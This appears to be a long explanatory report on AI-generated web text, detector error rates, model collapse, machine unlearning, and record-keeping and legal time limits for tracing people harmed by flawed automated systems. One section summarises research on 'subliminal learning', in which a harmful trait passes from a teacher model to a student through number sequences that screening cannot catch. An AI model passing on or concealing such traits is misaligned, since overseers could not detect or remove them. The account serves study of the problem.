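- Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 dated English articles and averages three commercial detectors. Graphite is a marketing agency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.
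- In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and used a free version of Pangram.
- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. They used two free detectors and corrected for their errors.

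| Study | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |

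The first three rows cover recent pages, and the last three cover everything online, much of which is older than ChatGPT. Even the highest figure is well below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report forecast for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. If the AI share of all new pages were also flat, the AI share of all existing pages would still rise, but more and more slowly. Visokay and colleagues found that its growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. AI text may therefore be spreading mainly outside articles, or people may be using AI to rewrite old pages. About four-fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations.

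### How far to trust the detectors

Web pages from before 2022 are a good test of AI detectors, because almost any flag on them is a mistake. In Visokay and colleagues' data, the free version of Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. A newer commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. The free version also caught only about 72% of fully AI-generated English test texts and 36% of those in other languages.

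If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 20% of English pages as AI-generated, with a false alarm rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72.5%, the true share is (20 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction and put the overall share between 22.9% and 24.4%. That range looks too narrow. Their second detector did little better than chance on English web pages, so the estimate depends heavily on one detector and on test texts that may not resemble the web.

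The gap between the two figures for all English pages, 10% and 33%, is hard to explain because both come from Common Crawl and rely mainly on the same detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text, which make up about 40% of the archive. If Pew's detector flagged none of those short pages, excluding them would raise its figure from 10% to about 17%, and correcting for detector errors would raise it to roughly 22%. Pew's stricter threshold for flagging a page probably explains some of the remaining gap.

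Detectors are much less reliable for single texts than for large samples. In a check by the Pew Research Center, two versions of the detector Pangram agreed on 96% of pages, mostly because both classed the great majority as human. The published agreement statistics imply that both versions flagged only about half of the pages that at least one flagged. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

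Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of a month's new web pages that was written by AI and the rate of false statements. They also found that AI-written pages were more alike than human-written ones, with an average similarity score a third higher.

### Model collapse

A loss of variety matters if developers train new models on the text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how *model collapse* can occur when each model learns from the output of the one before. The models first lose rare cases, and eventually their output barely resembles the original data. Finite samples alone are enough to cause this, but errors can also arise because a model may be unable to represent the data exactly or because training may not find the best fit.

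Suppose a very simple model describes people's heights with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has only a mean μ and a variance σ². The model estimates both from n people and generates n made-up heights. A second model estimates the mean and variance of those, generates n more, and so on:

x₁, …, xₙ ~ N(μₜ, σₜ²)

μₜ₊₁ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

σ²ₜ₊₁ = [(x₁ − μₜ₊₁)² + … + (xₙ − μₜ₊₁)²] / (n − 1)

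Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, but the typical variance still shrinks because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of its original value. Over many rounds, the typical variance falls to roughly e^(−1/(n−1)) of its previous value each round.

| Heights per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
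|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually falls to zero for any fixed sample size. But with 1,000 heights per round, the variance typically takes about 700 rounds to fall by half, and language models learn from far larger samples.

Rare items can disappear much sooner. If a model uses a word once per 1,000 words on average and generates 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If the word is missing, a new model trained only on that output can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

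Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real text, but only slightly worse when every round included a random 10% of the original data.

### Keeping the original data

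Developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the data in each round of training with adding to it. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write new stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error rose with every round. When the researchers kept all earlier stories, including the originals, the error stayed the same or fell. Extra data alone doesn't explain the difference, because the models also got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing number of synthetic ones.

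The paper explains the result with a simpler model, linear regression. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of squared error, so after 50 rounds the error is 50 times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error never reaches 1.65 times that of the first model.

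Details can be lost even when the average error is limited. When the researchers ran the same comparison with images of faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept the originals, and the generated faces lost features such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the language experiment, so that experiment did not test the loss of human writing.

Part of the later debate is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, two research groups disagreed about a chart in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group called it collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic because many assume that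 developers delete all earlier data, but they take the loss of rare data seriously.

Other results are less reassuring. In the mathematical model of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), even a small fixed share of low-quality synthetic data keeps the error above a minimum, however much data is added. *Model non-collapse* (2025) cites a proof that models can eventually degenerate if no fresh real data arrive, even when data accumulate. In Wang's experiments, using text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the data were synthetic, but not when half were. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that in clinical notes, the vocabulary shrank from 3,611 words to 62 when models trained only on synthetic data, and that mixing in real notes limited the damage.

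The standard precaution, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human data in the training set. If developers do that, future models probably won't become useless, but they seem more likely to lose rare knowledge gradually, which could go unnoticed for a long time. For example, if 1% of questions concern rare diseases and a model's error rate on those doubles from 10% to 20%, its overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.1%.

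### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that don't mention it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

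The main condition was that teacher and student start from the same or a closely matched base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start with the same internal settings and the first then changes slightly, training the second to imitate the first's output moves it in the same direction, whatever the output is about. Training a model with different settings on the same numbers has no such effect.

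The effect is also less reliable than the owl result suggests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that students only sometimes acquire the trait, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The paper covers only models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small digit-recognition network trained without it.

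These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary web text, which mixes the output of many different models with human writing. They are more relevant when a company trains a new model on the output of an older one from the same family. If the company later withdraws the older model because of a harmful trait, the new one may already have that trait, and checking the training data for harmful content might not reveal it.

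### What can still be corrected or removed

Retraction corrects the published record only one paper at a time. Elsevier first defended "vegetative electron microscopy" as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although its paper was about cellulose from bacteria, and later issued a correction. Such notices warn people who look up the paper, but they don't change copies elsewhere or models that have already learned the phrase. Automatic screening can find more cases. The Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million papers a week, but only for phrases and patterns that someone has already identified.

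Dated archives preserve text from before AI writing became common. Common Crawl goes back to 2008, so developers can return to almost entirely human writing, and training on it is the best protection against model collapse. But old text contains nothing about later events, and it has its own mistakes. The two Iranian papers date from 2017 and 2019, so a model trained only on pre-2022 text could still learn the nonsense phrase.

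Marking where text came from could also keep newer human writing identifiable. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, but people can remove it by rephrasing the text. Dolezal and colleagues prefer signed records showing that a person made something, similar to the C2PA standard, which attaches a record of a file's origin and edits to the file. A signature can show who published a claim but can't verify the claim, and neither method can identify the unmarked text already online.

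Filtering can remove some of that unmarked text before training. On a million English pages, a third of them AI-written, a filter with the error rates of the free Pangram detector would remove about 240,000 AI-written pages and wrongly delete 30,000 human ones. That would leave about 90,000 AI-written pages and reduce their share from 33% to 12%. In other languages, the filter would miss nearly two-thirds of the AI text. A filter for one known phrase is more precise, but it would also delete articles that explain the mistake.

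It is also unclear how much models gain from such filtering. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala and Namburi (2026) screen a whole dataset for signs of synthetic text, such as a shrinking vocabulary and missing rare phrases. In their small experiment, the synthetic text hadn't made the model less accurate, so they couldn't show that removing it helped. Removing more text than was synthetic risked making the model worse.

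Once a model has learned a false claim, the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without any of the pages that contain it. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a faster method, which divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, deleting one page means retraining only one model. This works well for a single person's record, but a claim copied across hundreds of websites would probably be in every part. Developers also normally train one large language model on all the data, rather than a separate model on each part.

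Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted content, but much of that content often remains in the model. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with such methods kept on average 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models, which is routinely done to run them on cheaper hardware. The same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts. This also brought back other removed facts, restoring 88% of the original accuracy.

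Suppressing the output may be enough for a nonsense phrase in a model that the company runs on its own servers, but not for dangerous information in a model that people can download and retrain. Even complete removal would change only the new version, so older copies would still contain the phrase or information.

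## Records needed to trace everyone a flawed system affected

An agency that scores people should be able to list everyone a flawed system affected, because it made a decision about each of them by name. Nobody can make such a list of the people who have read a chatbot's false claim. But after the agency stops the system, it can find the victims only if it still has the records.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, lacks the records to trace everyone affected in its oldest cases. Cursor reports that DUO visited about 4,000 students at home during pilots between 2009 and 2012. It is thought to have reclassified about 1,000 of them as living with their parents, which cut their grants. Because DUO kept poor records of this group, these students can be compensated only if they come forward themselves, in some cases 17 years later.

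Listing everyone a system processed takes little more than names, dates and consequences. Those records were enough in the main DUO case because the government decided to reverse every penalty that followed a risk-based check. Far more information is needed to identify everyone who would have fared better under a sound system, because someone has to work out what that system would have decided.

### What each record has to hold

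In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) decides what belongs in a record by leaving out one item at a time and asking what a later reader could no longer do. The table applies that test to a *decision log*, a stored record of each automated decision and what followed.

| Item in the log | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Person | Whom should the agency contact? |
| Time | Did the system already have the flaw? |
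| System version | Which set of rules or weights produced the score? |
| Inputs as they then stood | Would a corrected system have decided differently? |
| Score | Does a rerun of the old version give the original result? |
| Threshold or number of places | Did the error in the score change the outcome? |
| Human action | Did staff follow the score, overrule it or add criteria of their own? |
| Consequence | What did the person lose? |

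The log has to store each input value the system used, because the source record may change later. For example, a student may have lived 2 kilometres from her parents in 2014 and now live 90 kilometres away. If the log only points to her entry in the address register, a rerun will use the new distance and wrongly show that she was never at risk of a home visit.

Version records matter most for systems that change often. The Dutch childcare model got new weights with each round of training, but the data protection authority's eight scorecards start in March 2016, nearly three years after the model went into use. Unless someone has the earlier scorecards, nobody can recalculate the early scores, even with perfect records of the parents' incomes.

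*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and AI decide together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The DUO case supports this, since most of the disparity between students arose when employees chose whom to visit. Even a perfect log of the algorithm would have missed that part.

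Several organisations may also each hold part of the record of a single decision. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore covers whether a hiring system's logs show each call to an outside AI model, what the model returned and which version it was. The problem gets worse when a decision involves several AI agents. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log then captures the whole decision.

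A log can look complete and still be useless. Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented decision records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank. Real records have similar gaps. Brandes also looked at 25 statements of online platforms' reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small and from a different field, and a language model did the first round of coding, but the result suggests that a legal duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee usable ones.

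A format check can't detect a false record either. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who had falsified records or adjusted the content and timing of records. Officials gave false answers in the Dutch and Australian scandals, so falsification is a realistic possibility. Logging each decision automatically as it happens makes falsification harder, and so does comparing the log with records the agency can't easily rewrite, such as bank payments.

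### Replaying the decisions

*Replay* means running a corrected system on the logged inputs and listing everyone whose outcome changes. Running the old version first is sensible, because if it doesn't reproduce the logged scores, something in the log is wrong and the corrected results will be unreliable.

Suppose a city has three places on a training course and six applicants, A to F. A bug in its scoring system adds 10 points to the score of anyone who applied by phone, as B and E did.

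| Applicant | Logged score | Corrected score | Original outcome | Outcome on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 92 | Place | Place |
| B | 88 | 78 | Place | No place |
| C | 84 | 84 | Place | Place |
| D | 81 | 81 | No place | Place |
| E | 79 | 69 | No place | No place |
| F | 70 | 70 | No place | No place |

The bug cost D a place, although the system calculated D's score correctly. A search for wrong scores would therefore miss D and find only B, who gained from the bug, and E, who would not have got a place anyway.

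To find D, the city has to replay the whole round, including the applicants whose scores were right. It also has to know that there were three places. If it had instead admitted everyone with more than 80 points, D would have had a place from the start and the bug would have harmed nobody. If the city had deleted A's record, the replay would give A's place to B, and the city would wrongly conclude that B deserved one.

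The city could now offer D a place without taking B's away. Effects on later rounds are harder to correct. If D applied again the following year and got in, D may have taken a place that would have gone to someone else had D been admitted the first time. A replay can trace such effects for a round or two, but it relies on the assumption that everyone would have applied for the same things, which becomes less believable with each round.

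Human choices also limit what a replay can show. DUO visited only a small share of the students its algorithm rated as high risk, so rerunning the score with fairer weights would show whose rating changes but couldn't establish who would have avoided a visit. It is also unclear what the corrected system should be. DUO replaced its profile with random checks, which give every student the same small chance of a visit, so a replay can't identify the students who would have been spared. Reversing all the penalties avoided the need to identify them.

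A language model can give different answers to the same input. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses a small simulated chain of steps to show how this randomness can mislead an investigator. One step retrieves a 0 or a 1. A later step copies that value nine times out of ten and otherwise returns the other value, and the result is the average of the two steps' values. An investigator might test the retrieval by changing its value and replaying the chain with the same random draws. In the one run in ten where the later step returns the other value, the two changes cancel out and the result stays at one-half. The retrieval then appears to have had no effect, although it supplied one of the two values averaged.

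Mahale recommends recording the random draws so that an investigator can recognise such cases, but had no real system to test and used an artificial chain. For finding victims, whether the person would have got a different answer also matters more than which step was at fault. An agency could run the corrected system 100 times on a refused application. If the system approved the application 70 times, the agency would still have to decide whether that is enough for compensation, or whether to pay 70% of the loss.

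### How long the log has to last

All of this assumes the log still exists when someone discovers the harm. If a system makes decisions at a constant rate and the harm is discovered after eleven years, a log that keeps each entry for six months covers 6 of the 132 months, or about 4.5% of the decisions. The table compares three retention periods for the two Dutch systems, counting back from the journalists' report on DUO in June 2023 and the data protection authority's report on the childcare model in July 2020.

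| Log kept for | DUO's risk score | Childcare model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5% | 0% |
| 4 years | 36% | 51% |
| 10 years | 91% | 100% |

The zero comes from the order of events. The benefits office had stopped using the model eight months before the report, so a six-month log would have been empty by then. (In practice, an authority that is already investigating can tell an agency to stop deleting.)

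Records of the last six months cover a larger share of a system's decisions if its use has grown. If use doubles every year, they cover about 29% of all decisions over eleven years. But if the system scored everyone once, at launch, they cover almost none. Routine deletion also removes records of the oldest decisions first, and the victims of those decisions have lived with the consequences longest.

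The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). An organisation using such a system must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Mahale points out that Article 19 sets the same minimum for the company that provides the system. A suitable period for a benefits system is arguably much longer, but an organisation that wants to delete its logs early can cite the six-month minimum.

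None of these duties applies yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 exempts high-risk systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private lender that introduces a credit score in 2026 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to keep the logs. Simple scoring rules like DUO's may fall outside the Act.

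The Act is also vague about what a log should contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. Even that list leaves out the system version, the score, the threshold and the consequence for the person. European standards bodies are drafting a logging standard that might specify more.

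Mahale points out two mismatches. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months, so an investigator in year eight might learn exactly how a system worked without learning whom it refused. People affected by certain high-risk decisions have also had a right to an explanation of the system's role since August 2026, but the duty to keep logs that could support one starts in December 2027.

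California requires more of employers, who must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 October 2025. They also cover tools that only assist a human decision, as Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) explains, so an employer can't avoid them by claiming that a manager had the final say. Four years of records would still have covered only about a third of an eleven-year lag.

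### The conflict with data minimisation

Keeping all records for decades would solve the tracing problem but create a data protection problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, listed this storage limit and the AI Act's logging duties among possible conflicts between the two laws. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't resolve the matter, because it lets data protection law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

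The flags in Dutch parents' files did harm because caseworkers could still act on old suspicions. A log of risk scores kept for years could do the same unless staff who make new decisions are barred from seeing it.

*AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act*, from the privacy consultancy TechGDPR, suggests keeping technical documentation for ten years and ideally anonymising the logs, while deleting raw personal data much sooner. An auditor could still use anonymised logs to discover that a system had refused 2,000 people too many, but nobody could trace the people affected to notify them.

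Pseudonymised logs protect people's privacy while keeping them traceable. The agency replaces each name with a code and gives the list linking codes to names to an independent body, which opens it only after someone has established a flaw. The GDPR still treats such data as personal, so the agency would have to justify how long it keeps the logs. This would be easier if it named tracing victims as a purpose from the start and based the retention period on how long such flaws are known to take to detect. Keeping data indefinitely in case a problem emerges would be much harder to defend.

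Data on ethnicity or health are even more sensitive, but DUO's history shows how hard it is to measure bias without them. The European Union's amending regulation lets organisations use such data to find and correct bias if other data won't do. They must pseudonymise the data, restrict access, share them with nobody else, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An organisation that fixes its system promptly might therefore have to delete the data before anyone has used them to trace the people the old version harmed.

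The regulation also allows the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, to order organisations to retain data for the systems it supervises. Such an order can stop routine deletion during an investigation but can't recover data that has already been deleted. The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS, wrote in January 2026 that joint guidelines on the two laws would appear later that year. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) expected only a first draft soon, with a final version possibly by the end of the year.

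### Finding the childcare victims

The Dutch compensation agency relied on parents to apply, then looked for evidence in the files. By March 2026, it had used full assessments to recognise 14,805 parents whom its quick first check had missed, according to the government's answers to the standing finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën). They made up about a third of all recognised victims. Another 92 parents were recognised only after they objected to the outcome of the full assessment, and thousands of objections were still open.

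The committee asked how reliable the first check was, given the 14,805, and the government only repeated the number. The check appears to have performed very poorly, though the agency may have recognised some of these parents only because the benefits office couldn't prove that it had sent a letter, the problem NRC reported. Missing records can therefore make the list of victims too long as well as too short.

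Even when the records are good, assembling a parent's file takes time, because staff have to gather a few dozen to more than a thousand pages from several systems and black out other people's details. This took an average of 91 days in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026. If the first search finds no trace of an "intent or gross negligence" label, the parent can ask for another, but must say which year and benefit to check and why a label might be found there. That is very hard for parents who never knew about the label.

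A name isn't always enough to trace someone. In March 2026, 33 parents were still waiting for their full assessment because the agency couldn't reach them, despite repeated calls and cards. A log that will be used to find people ten years later needs an identifier that stays the same when they move.

### Correcting the kidney waiting list

The American correction for Black kidney patients made hospitals responsible for tracing the people affected. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network required every kidney transplant programme to check its waiting list, submit all corrections and confirm by 3 January 2024 that it had done so. Programmes also had to notify every candidate on the list twice, before and after the check. Patients who thought a hospital had overlooked them could therefore say so and look for old test results themselves.

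The candidates were easy to find because the waiting list already recorded race, whereas DUO had no such data. UNOS's *Implementation notice* describes a reporting tool that gave each programme a list of its candidates registered as Black or African American.

The next step was to recalculate patients' past kidney function estimates without the race-based formula. According to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*, a hospital had to document that a patient's estimate was above 20 with that formula but would have been 20 or lower without it. (Patients can start to collect waiting time at 20.) One old blood test was enough, because the calculation needs very little data. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) mentions only a patient's race, age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

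The 1999 formula raised Black patients' scores by 21%, so a patient's recorded score reached 20 only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 20/1.21, or about 16.5. If kidney function falls by 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 16.5 takes roughly 1.7 years, and the replay restores that time. The rate of decline is hypothetical, so the match with the actual median of 1.7 years is a coincidence, but the example shows how a modest error in a score can lead to years of waiting.

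HealthDay reports that the 21,119 corrected candidates got back 51,061 years in total. That is an average of 2.4 years each, well above the median, so some patients must have lost far more time than most. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the corrected candidates had received a kidney by June 2025.

Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down, much as D's place on the training course had gone to B. The transplant rate for patients who weren't Black didn't change significantly, perhaps partly because the total number of transplants rose. An average can't rule out that some individuals waited longer than they otherwise would have, but there is no sign of a large shift.

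Most Black candidates got no correction. CU Anschutz describes a separate analysis in which 32% of Black candidates' listings received one in the year after the rule began, and Rohan Khazanchi, who led the larger study, was surprised that the share was below a third. Some patients learned that they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier result to recalculate. Others probably have earlier results in the files of a hospital in another part of the country. Khazanchi suspects that some transplant centres had more staff to search for these results than others.

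The correction also started from the waiting list, so it could reach only people who were on it. Hospitals' reports would not include anyone who died before 2023, or whose doctor never referred them because their kidneys looked healthy enough.

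## Legal time limits and insurance for harms found late

Even people identified in the records may get nothing, because the right to claim compensation expires. In Michigan, some people wrongly accused of benefit fraud lost that right after six months, before state auditors had reported how often the accusations were wrong.

### When the clock starts

A *limitation period* is the time someone has to bring a legal claim. The simplest kind starts when the harm occurs. Under a *discovery rule*, it starts when the victim knew, or reasonably should have known, about the harm and its cause. This helps victims of harm discovered late but could leave a company open to claims forever, so many laws add a *long-stop*, a final date after which nobody can claim.

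Suppose a lender refuses a man a mortgage in 2027 because of a faulty score, and the law allows three years to claim. If the period runs from the refusal, it ends in 2030. A discovery rule would start the period when he learns of the fault, so if he learns of it in 2035, he would have until 2038. A ten-year long-stop running from the refusal would cut that to 2037, and would bar his claim entirely if he learned of the fault in 2038.

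Many legal systems also suspend the time limit while a defendant hides the harm. That could have mattered in the Dutch and Australian scandals, where officials gave false answers. But the victim usually has to show deliberate concealment, so the rule gives little help against a company that avoided testing its system for errors and therefore had no findings to conceal.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

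In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began deciding fraud cases automatically with a $47 million system called MiDAS. It also reopened claims from the previous six years, some from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. MiDAS applied fixed rules to matched data and was not AI in the modern sense. In one error similar to Robodebt's, the agency sometimes counted wages that employers had reported by the quarter against weeks in which the person had earned nothing.

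The penalty for fraud was four times the disputed amount, so $3,000 in benefits could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. The agency collected the debt from wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state's Auditor General, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal and many people never received notice of them.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that had not gone to appeal. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff also took part. (The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.) The agency added that in most of the reversed cases, people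 had received too much money but had not intended fraud. They may still have owed something, but not the penalty.

The damage went beyond the money the agency took. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, bankruptcies and people who were still failing credit checks years later.

Grant Bauserman drew benefits until March 2014. When the agency asked about suspected earnings, he and his former employer both said he had not worked there during that time. The agency accused him of fraud anyway, demanded $19,910 and took his tax refunds in June 2015. He sued that September on behalf of everyone in his position, and Teddy Broe and Karl Williams joined the case in October. Broe had missed the agency's letters because it sent them to an online account he no longer used.

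Michigan law gave the men six months to file a claim against the state or notice of one. The courts disagreed about when the six months began. The table shows each man's deadline under the three answers, based on the dates in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019).

| Six months counted from | Bauserman | Broe | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accusation (Court of Appeals) | 3 June 2015 | 15 January 2015 | 22 December 2012 |
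| The first seizure of money (Supreme Court) | 16 December 2015 | November 2015 | 16 November 2014 |
| The withdrawal of the accusation (Court of Claims) | 30 March 2016 | 4 May 2016 | Not yet running |
| *Date of the claim* | *9 September 2015* | *19 October 2015* | *19 October 2015* |

Under the Court of Appeals' rule, Bauserman's deadline would have passed 13 days before the agency took anything from him. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because people can't claim for lost property until they have lost it, and a letter is only notice that the agency intends to take it. Bauserman and Broe could therefore continue with their claims, but Williams was 11 months late.

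The agency accused Williams in June 2012, before MiDAS began deciding fraud cases, so the system may not have caused his original problem. The agency was still taking his money when the court ruled. If each deduction had started a new six-month period, he could have claimed for the recent ones, but he had not made that argument.

The State of Michigan (2022) explains that the ruling limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Anyone whose money it began taking earlier, in the system's first 17 months, was too late. Those people knew that money was missing from their wages, but few could have known that this was happening to thousands of others.

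The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that the remaining plaintiffs could seek money from the state for violating its constitution. They settled for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,000 people shared it, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The time limit doesn't explain the whole difference, because some of those people never had money taken.

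The agency also set aside $20.8 million for refunds after its own review. A government can voluntarily repay people even when a time limit bars them from suing.

### Why laws set time limits

One reason for time limits is that witnesses forget, companies delete files, and a court in 2040 may find it hard to judge what a careful developer would have done in 2026. Time limits also let companies and insurers close their books. In a separate opinion in the 2019 case, Chief Justice Bridget McCormack gave the example of someone who waits 50 years to complain that the government refused a permit for a church picnic, by which time there would probably be no witnesses left.

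Her opposite example was a law giving people 24 hours to object after officials confiscate a gun. She was unsure where six months falls between the two, and warned that some victims may lose their claims before they realise anyone has harmed them. She accepted the result for Williams only because he had conceded that the limit applied to him.

Lost evidence is a weaker reason for legal time limits on claims about automated decisions than on claims about car accidents, because a complete decision log is as accurate after ten years as on the first day. But companies often base how long they keep records on how long they can be sued, so a short time limit can itself cause evidence to disappear. Finality is a stronger reason, at least when neither the victim nor the defendant could have found the problem, but it seems weak when the defendant had the data to find it and the victim did not.

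### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even when the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, so the new rules will not help people harmed by today's systems.

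Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Even if they discover the harm later, they must sue within ten years of the product going on sale or into use. This limit rises to 25 years if a victim couldn't sue in time because an injury was slow to appear.

The 25-year limit therefore applies when an injury appears late, but not when only its cause is discovered late. Suppose a medical app recommends a dose that is too high. The patient can still claim if she develops kidney disease 12 years after the app went on sale, but not if she falls ill the next day and learns only after 12 years that the app was to blame. The directive preserves national rules on suspending the three-year period, but its text contains no such exception for the long-stop. A company that hid a defect for ten years might therefore escape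 liability under the directive, though victims may have other claims under national law.

A *substantial modification* starts a new ten-year period. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. If the company retrains its 2027 app in 2032 to prescribe for children, an unplanned use, the long-stop moves from 2037 to 2042. A routine bug fix does not move it. This gives companies an incentive to describe future changes broadly in their first risk assessment.

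The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. When a harm is discovered late, this defence will often be the main dispute. Countries may remove the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

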